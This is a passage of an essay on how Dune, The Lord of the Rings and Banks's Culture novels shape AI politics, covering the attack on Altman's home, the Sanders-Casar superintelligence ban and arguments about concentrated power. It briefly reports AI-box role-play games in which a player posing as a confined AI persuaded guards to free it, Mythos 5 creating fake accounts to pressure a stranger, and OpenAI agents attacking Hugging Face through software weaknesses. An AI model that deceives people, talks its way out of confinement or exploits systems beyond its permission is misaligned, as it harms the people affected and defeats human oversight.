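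*Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (Pethokoukis, 2026), which recommends Asimov's *Foundation* novels as a better guide, collects this post and several later uses. In 2023 the journalist Michael Cuenco published "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I." in *Compact* magazine. He wanted a "class truce" among everyone who stood to lose from AI, directed against those who stood to profit, and he wanted governments to make preventing human-level AI an explicit objective. Cuenco combined the commandment with the Reverend Mother's complaint about owners. More recently the AI critic Émile P. Torres predicted that masses of people would wage a jihad in the streets against a "posthuman elite", with bloodshed if necessary.

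In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) that deals with AI. According to McBryde, users of Instagram and X treated it as a manifesto against AI and announced that the Pope had finally declared the Butlerian Jihad. The Pope had made no such declaration. By then the phrase could refer to a novelist's background detail, a programme of economic reform or a papal letter, and it was unclear from the phrase alone whether someone using it wanted a law, a boycott or a fight.

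### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. The company said he had threatened to burn down the building. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found that Moreno-Gama had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, a chat service.

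The state charges include attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty to both on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026). He also faces two federal charges, attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill OpenAI's chief executive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge on 8 July set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Both sets of charges were still pending then. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was receiving treatment.

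Moreno-Gama had taken part in the online forums of groups that oppose AI development, including PauseAI and Stop AI. McBryde reports that both distanced themselves from the attack and emphasised that they advocate nonviolence. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". It said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other role in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI banned him after the attack. In his own response, Altman referred to Tolkien's Ring.

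The alias is weak evidence that *Dune* influenced the attack. In the writings that The Decoder quotes, Moreno-Gama argues that people should not build something more advanced than themselves, because advanced civilisations have often conquered or massacred less advanced ones. He then praises the warrior who is willing to die and to kill for an idea. Someone could hold these views without reading any novels, and millions of *Dune*'s readers have never attacked anyone. McBryde had nevertheless predicted that the phrase would pass from literature into politics and then into violence. His worry is reasonable in one respect, because calling a policy dispute a "jihad" presents it as a holy war.

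### Poulos against a holy war

Ever since James Poulos, an editor at the conservative outlet Blaze Media, published his 2021 book *Human Forever*, people have asked him when the real Butlerian Jihad would begin. His answer, in Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, is that he strongly opposes one.

Poulos argues mainly from the history of religious war. For about 500 years, he writes, Westerners have fought wars they considered so important that any means became sacred, killing millions of people and inventing ever more powerful weapons. He adds that each major advance in communications has set off another round of killing. He thinks people who believe that AI threatens everyone with slavery or death are likely to reason the same way. Poulos, who is a Christian, also doubts that a war in a fictional universe without Christ can offer any spiritual guidance.

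He says that probably the most important detail of the story is that humanity had to destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to defeat the machines there. That detail comes from the prequels' robot war, not the older story about human masters. His argument doesn't need it, and the "mob motivation" passage in *Chapterhouse: Dune* would have supported it better.

Poulos recommends that people freely press the "off" button instead. This is good advice for someone who relies too much on a chatbot, but it does not stop a company from leaving its machines running. His argument against holy war also does not apply to ordinary legislation. Governments have banned chemical weapons and leaded petrol without treating the bans as sacred, and a person can accept everything Poulos says about crusades and still want Congress to ban superintelligence.

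### Banning the machines

The commandment supports the simplest of the three policies, forbidding the machines themselves. In the novels the ban largely succeeds, and ten thousand years later no computer governs anyone.

Herbert made that outcome workable by inventing substitutes for the machines. Nobles employ *mentats*, people trained to calculate and analyse like computers. The navigators of the Spacing Guild steer starships with the help of a drug, the spice, which comes from a single planet. Without the spice, the ban would have ended most of humanity's trade and travel. An argument from the novels that civilisation can manage without thinking machines therefore depends on the spice. A real ban might still be worthwhile, but no comparable substitute is available, and people would lose whatever medicines and other inventions the forbidden systems would have produced.

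People in the novels also get around the prohibition. Wealthy households own practice machines for fencing, which Herbert gives an "aura of aristocratic vice" in *Dune Messiah*. Engineers on the planet Ix keep building devices that come close to breaking the commandment, or do break it, and Leto himself secretly uses one to record his thoughts. The machines in the young woman's vision resemble weapons that the Ixians are trying to develop. The rule therefore delayed the danger for ten thousand years but did not remove it, though someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone might gladly accept such a delay.

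### Restraining the owners

The Reverend Mother's line suggests a different policy of preventing the people who own AI from dominating everyone else. The novels give little reason to think the revolt is a good way to do this. Afterward, an emperor and noble families rule over subjects with few rights, the Guild has a monopoly on space travel, and the Bene Gesserit secretly breed the nobility for their own purposes. McBryde describes the result as stagnation.

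Herbert wanted emperors and dukes in his novel and could have given the same revolt a democratic ending, so a critic of bans can't cite *Dune* as proof that banning AI leads to feudalism. But one mechanism in the story would work elsewhere. When a law removes a cheap and plentiful tool, whoever controls the scarce alternative gains power. In *Dune*, that power goes to the Guild and the schools that train human minds. A government that banned advanced AI for the public but kept it for its own security services would gain power in the same way.

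Engineers may also need to do opposite things depending on whether the danger is the machine or its owner. Alignment, in the sense of obedience to the owner, makes people safer if the machine might escape control, but an obedient machine is more frightening if the danger is the owner, because it never refuses an order. The machines the Reverend Mother describes evidently obeyed. A law placing all advanced AI under elected control might have satisfied her, but it would not reassure someone who expects the AI to overpower whoever is nominally in charge.

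### Keeping human skills in use

Later in the same conversation, the Reverend Mother says that the revolt "took away a crutch" and "forced human minds to develop". People founded schools to train human talents, and two of those schools survive, the Guild and the Bene Gesserit. Some readers take from this that people should keep practising any skill they would not want to lose, whatever the law permits. Settecase, for example, argues for shunning generative AI and thinks narrow systems without consciousness are already doing more damage than the conscious machines people fear.

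This argument requires only the premise that people lose abilities they stop using, which is often true. It does not depend on hostile machines or tyrannical owners. *Popular Science* points to growing evidence that heavy use of AI tools affects people's thinking. The *Dune* novels exaggerate the reward for giving up the machines, since real training does not produce human computers or people who can detect every lie. They also limit that reward to a few people, while ordinary people lose the machines and get no mentat training.

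Giving up every machine is also more than is needed to preserve a skill. Schools already set some examinations without calculators, and airlines can have pilots practise flying by hand. Butler's letter strengthens the case for doing the same with AI. A society that has forgotten how to run its hospitals or power grid without AI can no longer switch the AI off safely, however good its laws are. Keeping such skills alive therefore also keeps a later ban possible.

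### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most ambitious attempt so far to turn a ban into American law. Commentators connected it with *Dune*. Pethokoukis wrote that the novel's prohibition had "found its way into legislation", and CounterVortex's podcast episode *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (2026), about Butler and Herbert as prophets, mentioned Sanders's proposal. Sanders himself used real disasters for comparison, warning of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

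The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

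| | The ban in Herbert's novels | The Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Any machine in the likeness of a human mind | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| What it allows | Machines that do not imitate thought | Less capable AI, and advanced AI that the new department approves |
| How it came about | 93 years of violent revolt | A vote in Congress, if it passes |
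| What enforces it | Religion and custom | A federal department and criminal penalties |
| Where it applies | Everywhere people live | The United States, which would seek treaties with other countries |

The two bans are most alike in their definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, counts as superintelligence even systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call such systems AGI, and news reports described superintelligence under the bill as AI that exceeds human abilities. The part of the definition that covers human-level systems, like the commandment, forbids a machine for resembling people, whether or not it is dangerous. The other part, which is only about danger, covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity",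 including by overthrowing the American government.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The scope of the ban would depend heavily on how the department interpreted the listed characteristics. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to put pressure on a stranger, so a strict official could say that it already deceives humans. The Erewhonians had the same difficulty with their mangle. People who want to stop a technology before it becomes dangerous have to forbid some things that are still harmless, and to argue about which ones.

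*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This has some of the Reverend Mother's resentment of the machines' owners, but the danger is different, because the owners she resented had full control of their machines. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the oligarchs will lose their power along with everyone else, so they have a selfish reason to support the ban. Some of their employees already support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

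Others agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for something "more measured". Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Herbert's novels don't address this objection, because his revolt spread through all of humanity and left no rival power with computers. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on treaties banning superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington. Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress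 that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

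## Tolkien's Ring and the question of who should hold AI

President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" assumes that somebody should have it. In J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55), the heroes acquire the Ring, a weapon that could win their war, and decide to destroy it. People who worry about who will control AI often use this story, though they disagree about whether the Ring stands for the power AI would give its owner, the AI itself, or the owner's wish to be in charge.

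### What the Ring does and who refuses it

In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the Dark Lord Sauron made the One Ring to rule the wearers of other magic rings, and put much of his own power into it. He lost it in a war long before the story opens, and it has since come to Frodo, a hobbit, one of a small and rustic people. The Ring makes an ordinary wearer invisible and lengthens his life, while a powerful wearer could use it to command others. It also takes hold of whoever keeps it. The wizard Gandalf tells Frodo about Sméagol, who strangled his friend for the Ring moments after first seeing it, and later came to hate it but could not get rid of it. "A Ring of Power looks after itself," Gandalf explains. When he invites Frodo to try destroying it, Frodo means to throw it into the fire but finds that he has put it back in his pocket.

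Frodo then offers the Ring to Gandalf, who refuses in alarm. Gandalf says that the Ring would reach his heart through pity for the weak and the wish for "strength to do good", and that he would end up like Sauron. He dares not even keep it safe and unused. When Frodo later offers it to Galadriel, an elf ruler, she imagines herself as a beautiful and terrible queen in Sauron's place, and she also refuses.

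Boromir comes from Minas Tirith, a city close to Sauron's land that has done much of the fighting. He thinks it is mad not to use Sauron's own weapon against him, and he tries to take it from Frodo by force. In Tolkien's *The Two Towers* (1954), his younger brother Faramir has Frodo in his power but says, "I would not take this thing, if it lay by the highway," even if he alone could use it to save the city. Faramir does not want a victory won with that weapon, which is a slightly different reason from Gandalf's fear of what he would become.

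### Tolkien on machines and real wars

Tolkien said he disliked allegory and preferred "applicability", which leaves readers free to make their own comparisons, so nobody can claim that the Ring simply *is* AI or the atomic bomb. But he did connect it with technology. In his *Letter to Milton Waldman, publisher, 1951*, he called the Ring a symbol of "the will to mere power". He wrote that the desire for power is a desire to make "the will more quickly effective" and leads to "the Machine (or Magic)". By this he meant relying on outside devices instead of developing one's own talents, or using those talents for "bulldozing the real world, or coercing other wills".

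An AI agent that carries out its owner's orders in seconds makes the will more quickly effective, but so does a pocket calculator, and the part of the definition about outside devices would rule out nearly every tool people own. Tolkien was more lenient elsewhere. According to a passage on Tolkien Gateway, an online encyclopedia of his work, magic in the story is good or bad only because of its motive, purpose or use, and the worst motive is to dominate other free wills. Tolkien Gateway's *Letter 181* adds an exception for power that people accept by "the assent of their reason". This test is more useful for AI because it distinguishes systems that change people's minds with good evidence from systems that manipulate them.

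Some readers took the novel to be about the Second World War. Tolkien denied this in a foreword to the second edition and described how the plot would have differed if the real war had inspired it. The Ring "would have been seized and used against Sauron", and the victors would have enslaved him and occupied his fortress. Saruman, a wizard studying how such rings are made, would have found the missing pieces of his research in the confusion and made a Great Ring of his own. Both sides would have despised hobbits, who would not have survived long even as slaves.

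This unwritten version is closer to AI than the novel is, because a second party can complete the research needed to make the decisive weapon. The first side to use the weapon therefore does not remain the only one that has it.

### A single project with decisive power

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, applies the story to a scenario in which one project reaches AGI first and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He thinks such a project might be evil by the standards of common-sense morality, whatever its intentions, because it would suddenly take power away from every other country, organisation and person without asking them, even if some of them were happy with the result. He contrasts this with legitimate ways of gaining influence, such as winning people over to one's values or earning money by selling them things. He thinks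 a large coalition of nations would be better than a company, but it would still need the agreement of its citizens, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing very fast.

Even a kind ruler would leave everyone else at his mercy. Cotton-Barratt compares this to slavery, which is unacceptable even under a benevolent master. He borrows the comparison from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power.

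He also doubts that such a ruler would do as much good as hoped. Competition forces a company to give some weight to what its customers want, and a project with no rivals would lack that pressure. The project would also always have a reason to postpone sharing its power, since keeping it leaves more options open. And it might commit the world to one vision of the future before people had debated the alternatives.

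AI, unlike the Ring, has no spell on it, so the most useful part of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* is its explanation of how power corrupts. Most people have both good and selfish motives, and they behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Bad motives are hard to hide, so it is often easier to acquire better ones. Someone with enough power no longer needs anybody's approval, and the people around him stop telling him bad news. He may also have done wrong to gain power and then persuaded himself that it was justified. Cotton-Barratt thinks this applies to organisations as well as individuals, and that a powerful organisation will also attract people who want to take it over.

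His essay is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best option, because many competing projects could find it harder to agree on safety standards. In the novel, every good use of the Ring turns to evil, but he "wouldn't take this narrative too literally", since nothing in AI itself makes its uses bad. He chose the image because he hoped it would affect people more than an abstract argument. He thinks the few people who may one day have to decide will easily see the benefits, and he wants them to be as aware of the downsides as Faramir was.

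If one dominant project is the danger, having several should reduce it. Cotton-Barratt calls this possibility "Three Rings". Three projects would have to compete for customers, who would become more capable themselves and could then demand proof that the AI systems they were buying had no secret loyalty to the developer. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it, though they might also collude. The name is slightly unfortunate, because the Three Rings in the novel do not hold the One in check. The elves use them to heal and preserve, and the rings lose their power when the One is destroyed.

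### The Ring as a hostile intelligence

Other readers argue that the Ring is a hostile AI with aims of its own. They cite Gandalf's explanation that it abandoned Sméagol because he was no further use to it and it was trying to return to its master. It also tempts each person differently. Boromir imagines leading armies. Sam, Frodo's gardener, has a vision of the wastes of Mordor turned into an enormous garden at his command. He decides that this is probably a trick and that one small garden is all he needs.

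The Ring needs a wearer and cannot make itself stronger, so on this reading it resembles an AI that people have confined, like the prisoner in Vinge's locked house. The practical question is then who should guard it. In the novel, the experts on magic rings are afraid to touch this one, while hobbits, who have simple morals and small ambitions, carry it for years. Yudkowsky once wrote a parody in which Bilbo puts on the Ring to think of a better plan. Defenders of the hostile-AI reading reply that this amounts to asking a smarter enemy how to control it.

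In a series of role-playing games, one AI safety researcher played a confined AI and had a few hours to persuade another, by text, to let it out. The "AI" seems to have won about half the time. Prison guards, by contrast, rarely release anyone, however clever the prisoner. This gives some support to the idea that people who pride themselves on changing their minds may be the wrong people to guard an AI. Critics answer that the rules obliged the guard to keep talking, and that a real guard who opens the door can expect to be punished.

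The novel gives this theory less support than it seems to. Gandalf believes that Sméagol's people were related to hobbits, and Sméagol committed murder for the Ring almost at once. Simple goodness helps Frodo resist the Ring for a long time, but at the end of the journey he stands over the fire that could destroy it and claims it for himself. The Ring is destroyed only because Sméagol bites it off his hand and falls in.

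Stubborn guards would also protect only against persuasion. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for weaknesses in software rather than trying to persuade anyone, and a guard's moral character has no effect on those weaknesses. A guard whom no argument could move would ignore the AI's good advice along with the bad, which would remove much of the reason for having the AI.

### The wish to be the one in control

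After the attack on his home in April 2026, Altman wrote in a blog post that AGI has a "'ring of power' dynamic" and drives people to behave wildly, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He said the Ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself, and offered this as an explanation for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies.

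Others had already used the image against Altman. *OpenAI #13*, a commentary on the company, describes a TED interview in which Chris Anderson showed him a picture of the Ring and raised Elon Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman. Anderson noted that the charge might apply to Musk as well. Altman asked for examples of what he had done, and the commentary lists eight, starting with OpenAI's attempt to convert from a nonprofit into a business.

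The novel fits Altman's diagnosis well. Wanting the Ring is enough to ruin Boromir, who never wears it, and Saruman, who never sees it. A company could similarly start cutting corners years before it had built anything decisive, because it could not bear to let a rival do so first.

Altman proposes sharing the technology so that nobody has the Ring. He wants democratic institutions to stay in charge and OpenAI to be only "a voice and a stakeholder". Two weeks later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made the same point more generally, presenting a choice between a future in which a few hold power and one in which many do. OpenAI likewise writes in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed".

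PC Gamer's reporter wondered why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is democracy. The novel also illustrates a problem with Altman's remedy better than it supports him. Sauron gave nine rings to mortal men, who gained real power from them but became his slaves because he kept the One Ring that ruled the rest. Similarly, a company that lets a billion people use its model but can still alter the model or cut off any of them has distributed the benefits of AI and kept control. Altman's remedy would need some way for outsiders to overrule the company.

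The company could give up control by publishing its models for anyone to run and modify, but that would also give them to people who want to build weapons. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced systems. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them, and rejects "openness at all costs". Such a commons would at least create another centre of power, but it would need rules about whom to admit, so somebody would still have to decide who may work with dangerous systems.

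### The argument in four premises

The argument for treating AI as the characters treat the Ring has four premises:

1. The power corrupts anyone who holds it.
2. Nobody can use it well.
3. There is only one of it.
4. Someone can destroy it for good.

A person has reason to refuse the Ring because it corrupts whoever holds it and cannot be used for good. Refusing it is still dangerous, since somebody else could pick it up. When Frodo wishes he had thrown it away, Gandalf tells him that rings like this "have a way of being found", and that this one would certainly have reached Sauron. The plan to destroy it makes sense only because there is a single Ring and a fire that can melt it.

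*Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, an essay about control of artificial superintelligence, disputes the idea that power corrupts anyone who holds it. It argues that most people are basically good in good circumstances, and that secure, absolute power would provide the best circumstances, because a loyal superintelligence would tell the ruler the truth and make everything easy. A dictator who fears a coup and hears only flattery has reasons for cruelty that this ruler would lack. Cotton-Barratt concedes a little of this, since someone with absolute power would no longer need to do wrong to keep it. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one* replies that people often improve morally through hard work and unpleasant emotions, which they seldom choose, so a ruler who could avoid all discomfort might stop improving.

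Neither side has a case to study, because nobody has ever held such power. But the argument requires only that many people would rule badly and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones, not that everyone would be corrupted. Even in the novel, Bilbo gives up the Ring, though only with a good deal of help from Gandalf. Suppose nine people in ten would rule well. Giving one person permanent control of the world would then carry a one-in-ten risk of permanent tyranny, and the real risk would probably be higher, because the people who fight hardest for such a position are not a random sample.

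The premise that nobody can use the Ring well is plainly false of AI in general, since people use AI to translate letters and write software without dominating anybody. By Tolkien's test of motive and use, AI is less like the Ring, which Sauron made for domination, than like magic as a whole, which both sides in the novel practise. The premise is much more plausible for using AI to gain decisive power over everyone else. Anyone who condemns a medical chatbot by comparing it to the Ring would need to show that building the chatbot leads to that use. This may be true of the largest general-purpose models, which companies improve for ordinary customers and could also use to overpower rivals.

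There is only one Ring, so if Frodo has it, Sauron does not. But a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, and several companies can develop similar models independently. An AI could become like the One Ring only if its owner used an early lead to stop everyone else. Cotton-Barratt fears this scenario, and people still have time to prevent it, whereas Sauron finished his Ring long before Frodo was born.

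Frodo's companions need to destroy the Ring only once, because Sauron put so much of his strength into it that he cannot simply make another. A company that deleted its best AI model would still have the engineers who built it, and its competitors would still have the published research. A government can shut down data centres and control the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, but it would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

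Renouncing the Ring also brought losses, which people tend to forget. Tolkien explains in *Letter 181* that when the One Ring was destroyed, the elves' efforts at preservation "fell to bits", leaving them only weariness in Middle-earth, so Galadriel left. When she refused the Ring, she knew this would happen.

Only a narrower version of the novel's argument applies to AI. It is a good reason to stop anyone, even people with excellent intentions, from gaining sole control of superintelligence, but it does not show that AI in general is evil or that one heroic act could get rid of it.

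### Boromir's case

Boromir's argument for using the Ring has a serious version, though people usually cite him as an example of a man the Ring has fooled. The argument is that if we hold back from a dangerous power, somebody worse will get it first, and everyone else will suffer because we wanted to stay blameless. This is probably the most common reason companies and governments give for building AI they consider dangerous.

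Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Rate a world in which nobody gains decisive power at 100, one in which we gain it at 60, and one in which our rival does at 20. If we race and have a 70% chance of winning, the expected value is

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48

If we hold back, and the rival then gains decisive power with probability *r*, the expected value is

20*r* + 100(1 − *r*) = 100 − 80*r*

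Racing is better whenever *r* is above 0.65. If the rival is certain to succeed without us, holding back is worth only 20, and Boromir is clearly right. He is still right even if power would corrupt us badly, as long as we would remain somewhat better than the rival.

Each reply to him changes one of these numbers. Gandalf argues that winning would make us more like the enemy, so it is worth less than we think. A second reply is that a race leaves less time for safety work, which makes the AI more likely to escape everyone's control. The table applies each reply separately to the original case.

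| Assumption | Value of racing | Racing is better if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 48 | 65% |
| Racing adds a 20% chance that AI escapes all control, worth 0 | 38.4 | 77% |
| Power corrupts us, so that our winning is worth 30 | 27 | 91% |

A third reply is that *r* depends partly on what we do. A rival may be racing mainly because we are, and would stop if we could prove that we had. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* describes how this sort of fear can work within one country. Acting on Boromir's argument, a company might concentrate control over its AI for public-spirited reasons, because it feared that the government would seize power. The government might then act on the same argument and force its way in, perhaps out of a real concern for national security. It would find this easier if AI had already replaced most of the staff, because it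 would need fewer people's cooperation.

The argument also assumes that the rival is worse. Nobody in the novel doubts this about Sauron, but in a real contest each side may be sure that the other is worse, and at most one of them can be right.

Gandalf and his allies can reject Boromir's plan without leaving the Ring to Sauron, because destroying it brings *r* down to zero. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an international agreement that lets each side check on the others. Without one, Boromir's argument is much stronger in our world than in his. Faramir would still refuse, since he will not use the weapon even to save his city. Many people admire this refusal in a fictional captain, but few would accept it from a government responsible for their safety.

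### Gandalf in an encyclical

*Magnifica Humanitas*, the papal letter that some internet users greeted as a Butlerian Jihad, is also the first encyclical to quote Tolkien. In paragraph 213, Pope Leo XIV repeats a speech of Gandalf's that begins "It is not our part to master all the tides of the world". Gandalf says people should do what they can for the years in which they live and root out the evil in the fields they know, so that those who come after have clean earth to till. ChurchPOP's *Pope Leo Put Gandalf in His First Encyclical* explains that the Pope is answering people who despair because AI seems too large a force for anyone to resist. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo quoted Gandalf* likewise reads the passage as a reply to those who ask what one person can do. The Pope adds that a "civilization of love" will come from many "small and steadfast acts of fidelity", not from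 one spectacular gesture.

The passage does not mention the Ring and makes a different argument. The Ring argument is that the few people who might gain enormous power should refuse it, while Gandalf's speech offers advice to everyone else. A teacher or a programmer can follow that advice without believing that power always corrupts or that AI is a single thing somebody could destroy. The advice also leaves open whether governments should ban superintelligence.

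Jonathan Mulrooney, who teaches Tolkien at the College of the Holy Cross, points out in Holy Cross Magazine's *What is 'The Lord of the Rings' Doing* that Gandalf makes the speech just before a battle, as he tries to rally the leaders of the West. They are about to march on Mordor with an army much too small to win, hoping to distract Sauron while Frodo reaches Mount Doom. Their courage would have achieved very little if nobody had been on the way to destroy the Ring. Small acts of fidelity may also not be enough if one company or government is about to gain decisive power, so the Pope's advice works best alongside a policy for preventing that.

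### Palantir and Anduril

Mulrooney also thinks the Pope chose Tolkien knowing that others were misusing him. The most visible dispute is over company names. The investor Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, which analyses data for armies, police forces and immigration authorities, and named it after the seeing-stones in the novel. Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and is named after a hero's sword. According to The Bulwark's *How the Tech Right Learned to Love Mordor*, there is also Mithril Capital, named after a precious metal, and Narya Capital, co-founded by Vice President JD Vance and named after one of the elves' Three Rings.

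On a podcast, Luckey defended himself and Thiel against critics who had complained that they missed the point of the books. He quoted C. S. Lewis, Tolkien's friend, who thought the novel was largely about the hobbits discovering that their comfortable life depends on forgotten powers that protect them. This implies that a peaceful country needs someone to make its weapons. The Bulwark answers that Tolkien combined moral clarity with humility and an awareness of human weakness, which it finds lacking in these companies' founders. It compares them to Boromir, who calls the Ring "a gift to the foes of Mordor".

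Luckey is right that the novel is not pacifist. Its heroes fight, and soldiers whom the hobbits barely notice guard their borders. But Lewis's remark defends swords, which doesn't address the critics' worry about technologies that resemble the Ring. Aragorn, who carries the sword Andúril into battle, never tries to take the Ring. Faramir, also a soldier, says he loves a sword only for what it defends. An arms company can fairly cite that part of the story in support of weapons that defend a country and are controlled by its elected leaders. That argument becomes weaker as the weapons begin to give their owners power over everyone else.

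The name Palantir is more appropriate than either side usually admits. The stones in the novel are not evil, although The Bulwark jokes that a palantír gives its user knowledge in exchange for his soul. Elves made the stones, and Aragorn uses one successfully. But Sauron has another, and he uses it to influence what Denethor, Boromir's father and the ruler of Minas Tirith, can see in his. Denethor sees real enemy forces, but so selectively that he concludes the war is lost and kills himself. Sauron also draws the wrong conclusion when he sees a hobbit in a stone and assumes that Saruman has captured the Ring-bearer. For a company that sells intelligence to governments, this is a warning that a true picture can still mislead, especially if somebody else chooses what it shows.

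## Hopeful futures and the charge that technologists misread them

While Thiel and Luckey borrowed company names from Tolkien, other technologists have borrowed whole futures, usually happy ones, from novels or television series. They use these futures to show audiences where AI is heading, much as worried people use *The Terminator*. A growing number of historians and novelists say that these technologists have misunderstood the stories they love.

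### The Culture

Educating Silicon (2025), a blog on AI, reports that when people are asked what a good future with AI looks like, by far the most common answer is the Culture, a galactic civilisation in a series of books by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, published between 1987 and 2012. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds and make the important decisions. The Culture's people have no money, no need to work and almost no laws. Banks clearly preferred this society to its rivals, but he also wrote that its humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", a line quoted in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026).

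In 2018 Elon Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about, and his company SpaceX lands rockets on barges named after ships in Banks's novels. "In those books, money doesn't exist," he said in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and he guessed that improvements in AI and robotics would eventually make money irrelevant in real life too. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that this would happen by 2036. He said robots would supply more than anyone could consume, and people would work only for pleasure, as some now grow vegetables.

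In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his hopeful essay of October 2024, Amodei cites *The Player of Games* to argue that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" (quoted in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a 2024 MetaFilter discussion). In the novel, a Culture citizen visits a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by an elaborate game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei thinks the Culture's values succeed because they are the sum of many small decisions with clear moral force, which tend to bring people onto the same side.

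The novel supports this less well than he suggests. The Minds manipulate the player into going and send a disguised, heavily armed drone with him. The emperor dies when the drone reflects a shot aimed at the player. The empire therefore falls to deception and superior technology as well as to better values. Boucher and McAvan emphasise Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does wrong in the hope of doing good. They argue that a reader who misses Banks's irony could conclude that manipulation is acceptable whenever the aims are good.

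For AI risk, the most important assumption is that the Minds are kind. Banks made them so, and his novels contain no method that an engineer could copy. In *Consider Phlebas*, a man named Horza objects to the Culture and fights for its enemies, a brutal theocracy, because, as he tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines." Anyone who wants to live in the Culture has to accept that people will never again be in charge, and needs a reason besides Banks's word to expect the machines to treat them well.

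### What abundance would require

In August 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson attacked Musk's use of Banks in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026). He finds four assumptions in Banks's novels: AI produces limitless abundance, its priorities match those of humans and similar species, people can travel between galaxies, and the universe is full of other civilisations. He considers the first two very unlikely and thinks the last two probably violate the laws of physics.

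Ferguson is right to doubt the abundance, because robots cannot make everything that people want. Suppose a household spends 70 of its 100 units of income on things robots can make, and 30 on living in a particular city. If robots cut the cost of those things by nine tenths, the household has 93 left for housing. But so do its neighbours, and the city has no more land than before, so they can bid the price of a home up from 30 towards 93. Who lives there still depends on money. Banks avoids this problem by giving everyone room on ships and artificial worlds. The space travel that Ferguson sets aside therefore helps make the abundance possible.

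The Culture also has no owners, whereas Musk's companies would own the robots. According to Fortune (2026), he wants humanoid robots to provide 80% of Tesla's value, and his wealth exceeded $1.1 trillion after SpaceX went public in June. If wages disappear, somebody has to decide who receives what the robots produce. Banks, a socialist, gave a socialist answer. Musk has suggested a "universal high income", which a government or an owner would have to pay.

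Ferguson says that nobody can understand AI's possible effects without reading science fiction, and he recommends William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and a novella by Ted Chiang about raising AIs from infancy. He objects to Musk's choice of Banks, partly because of Banks's opinions. He would bet against a prophet who was a "Scottish nationalist-socialist-anti-Zionist", but those opinions have no bearing on how much robots will produce.

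### Star Trek and *Her*

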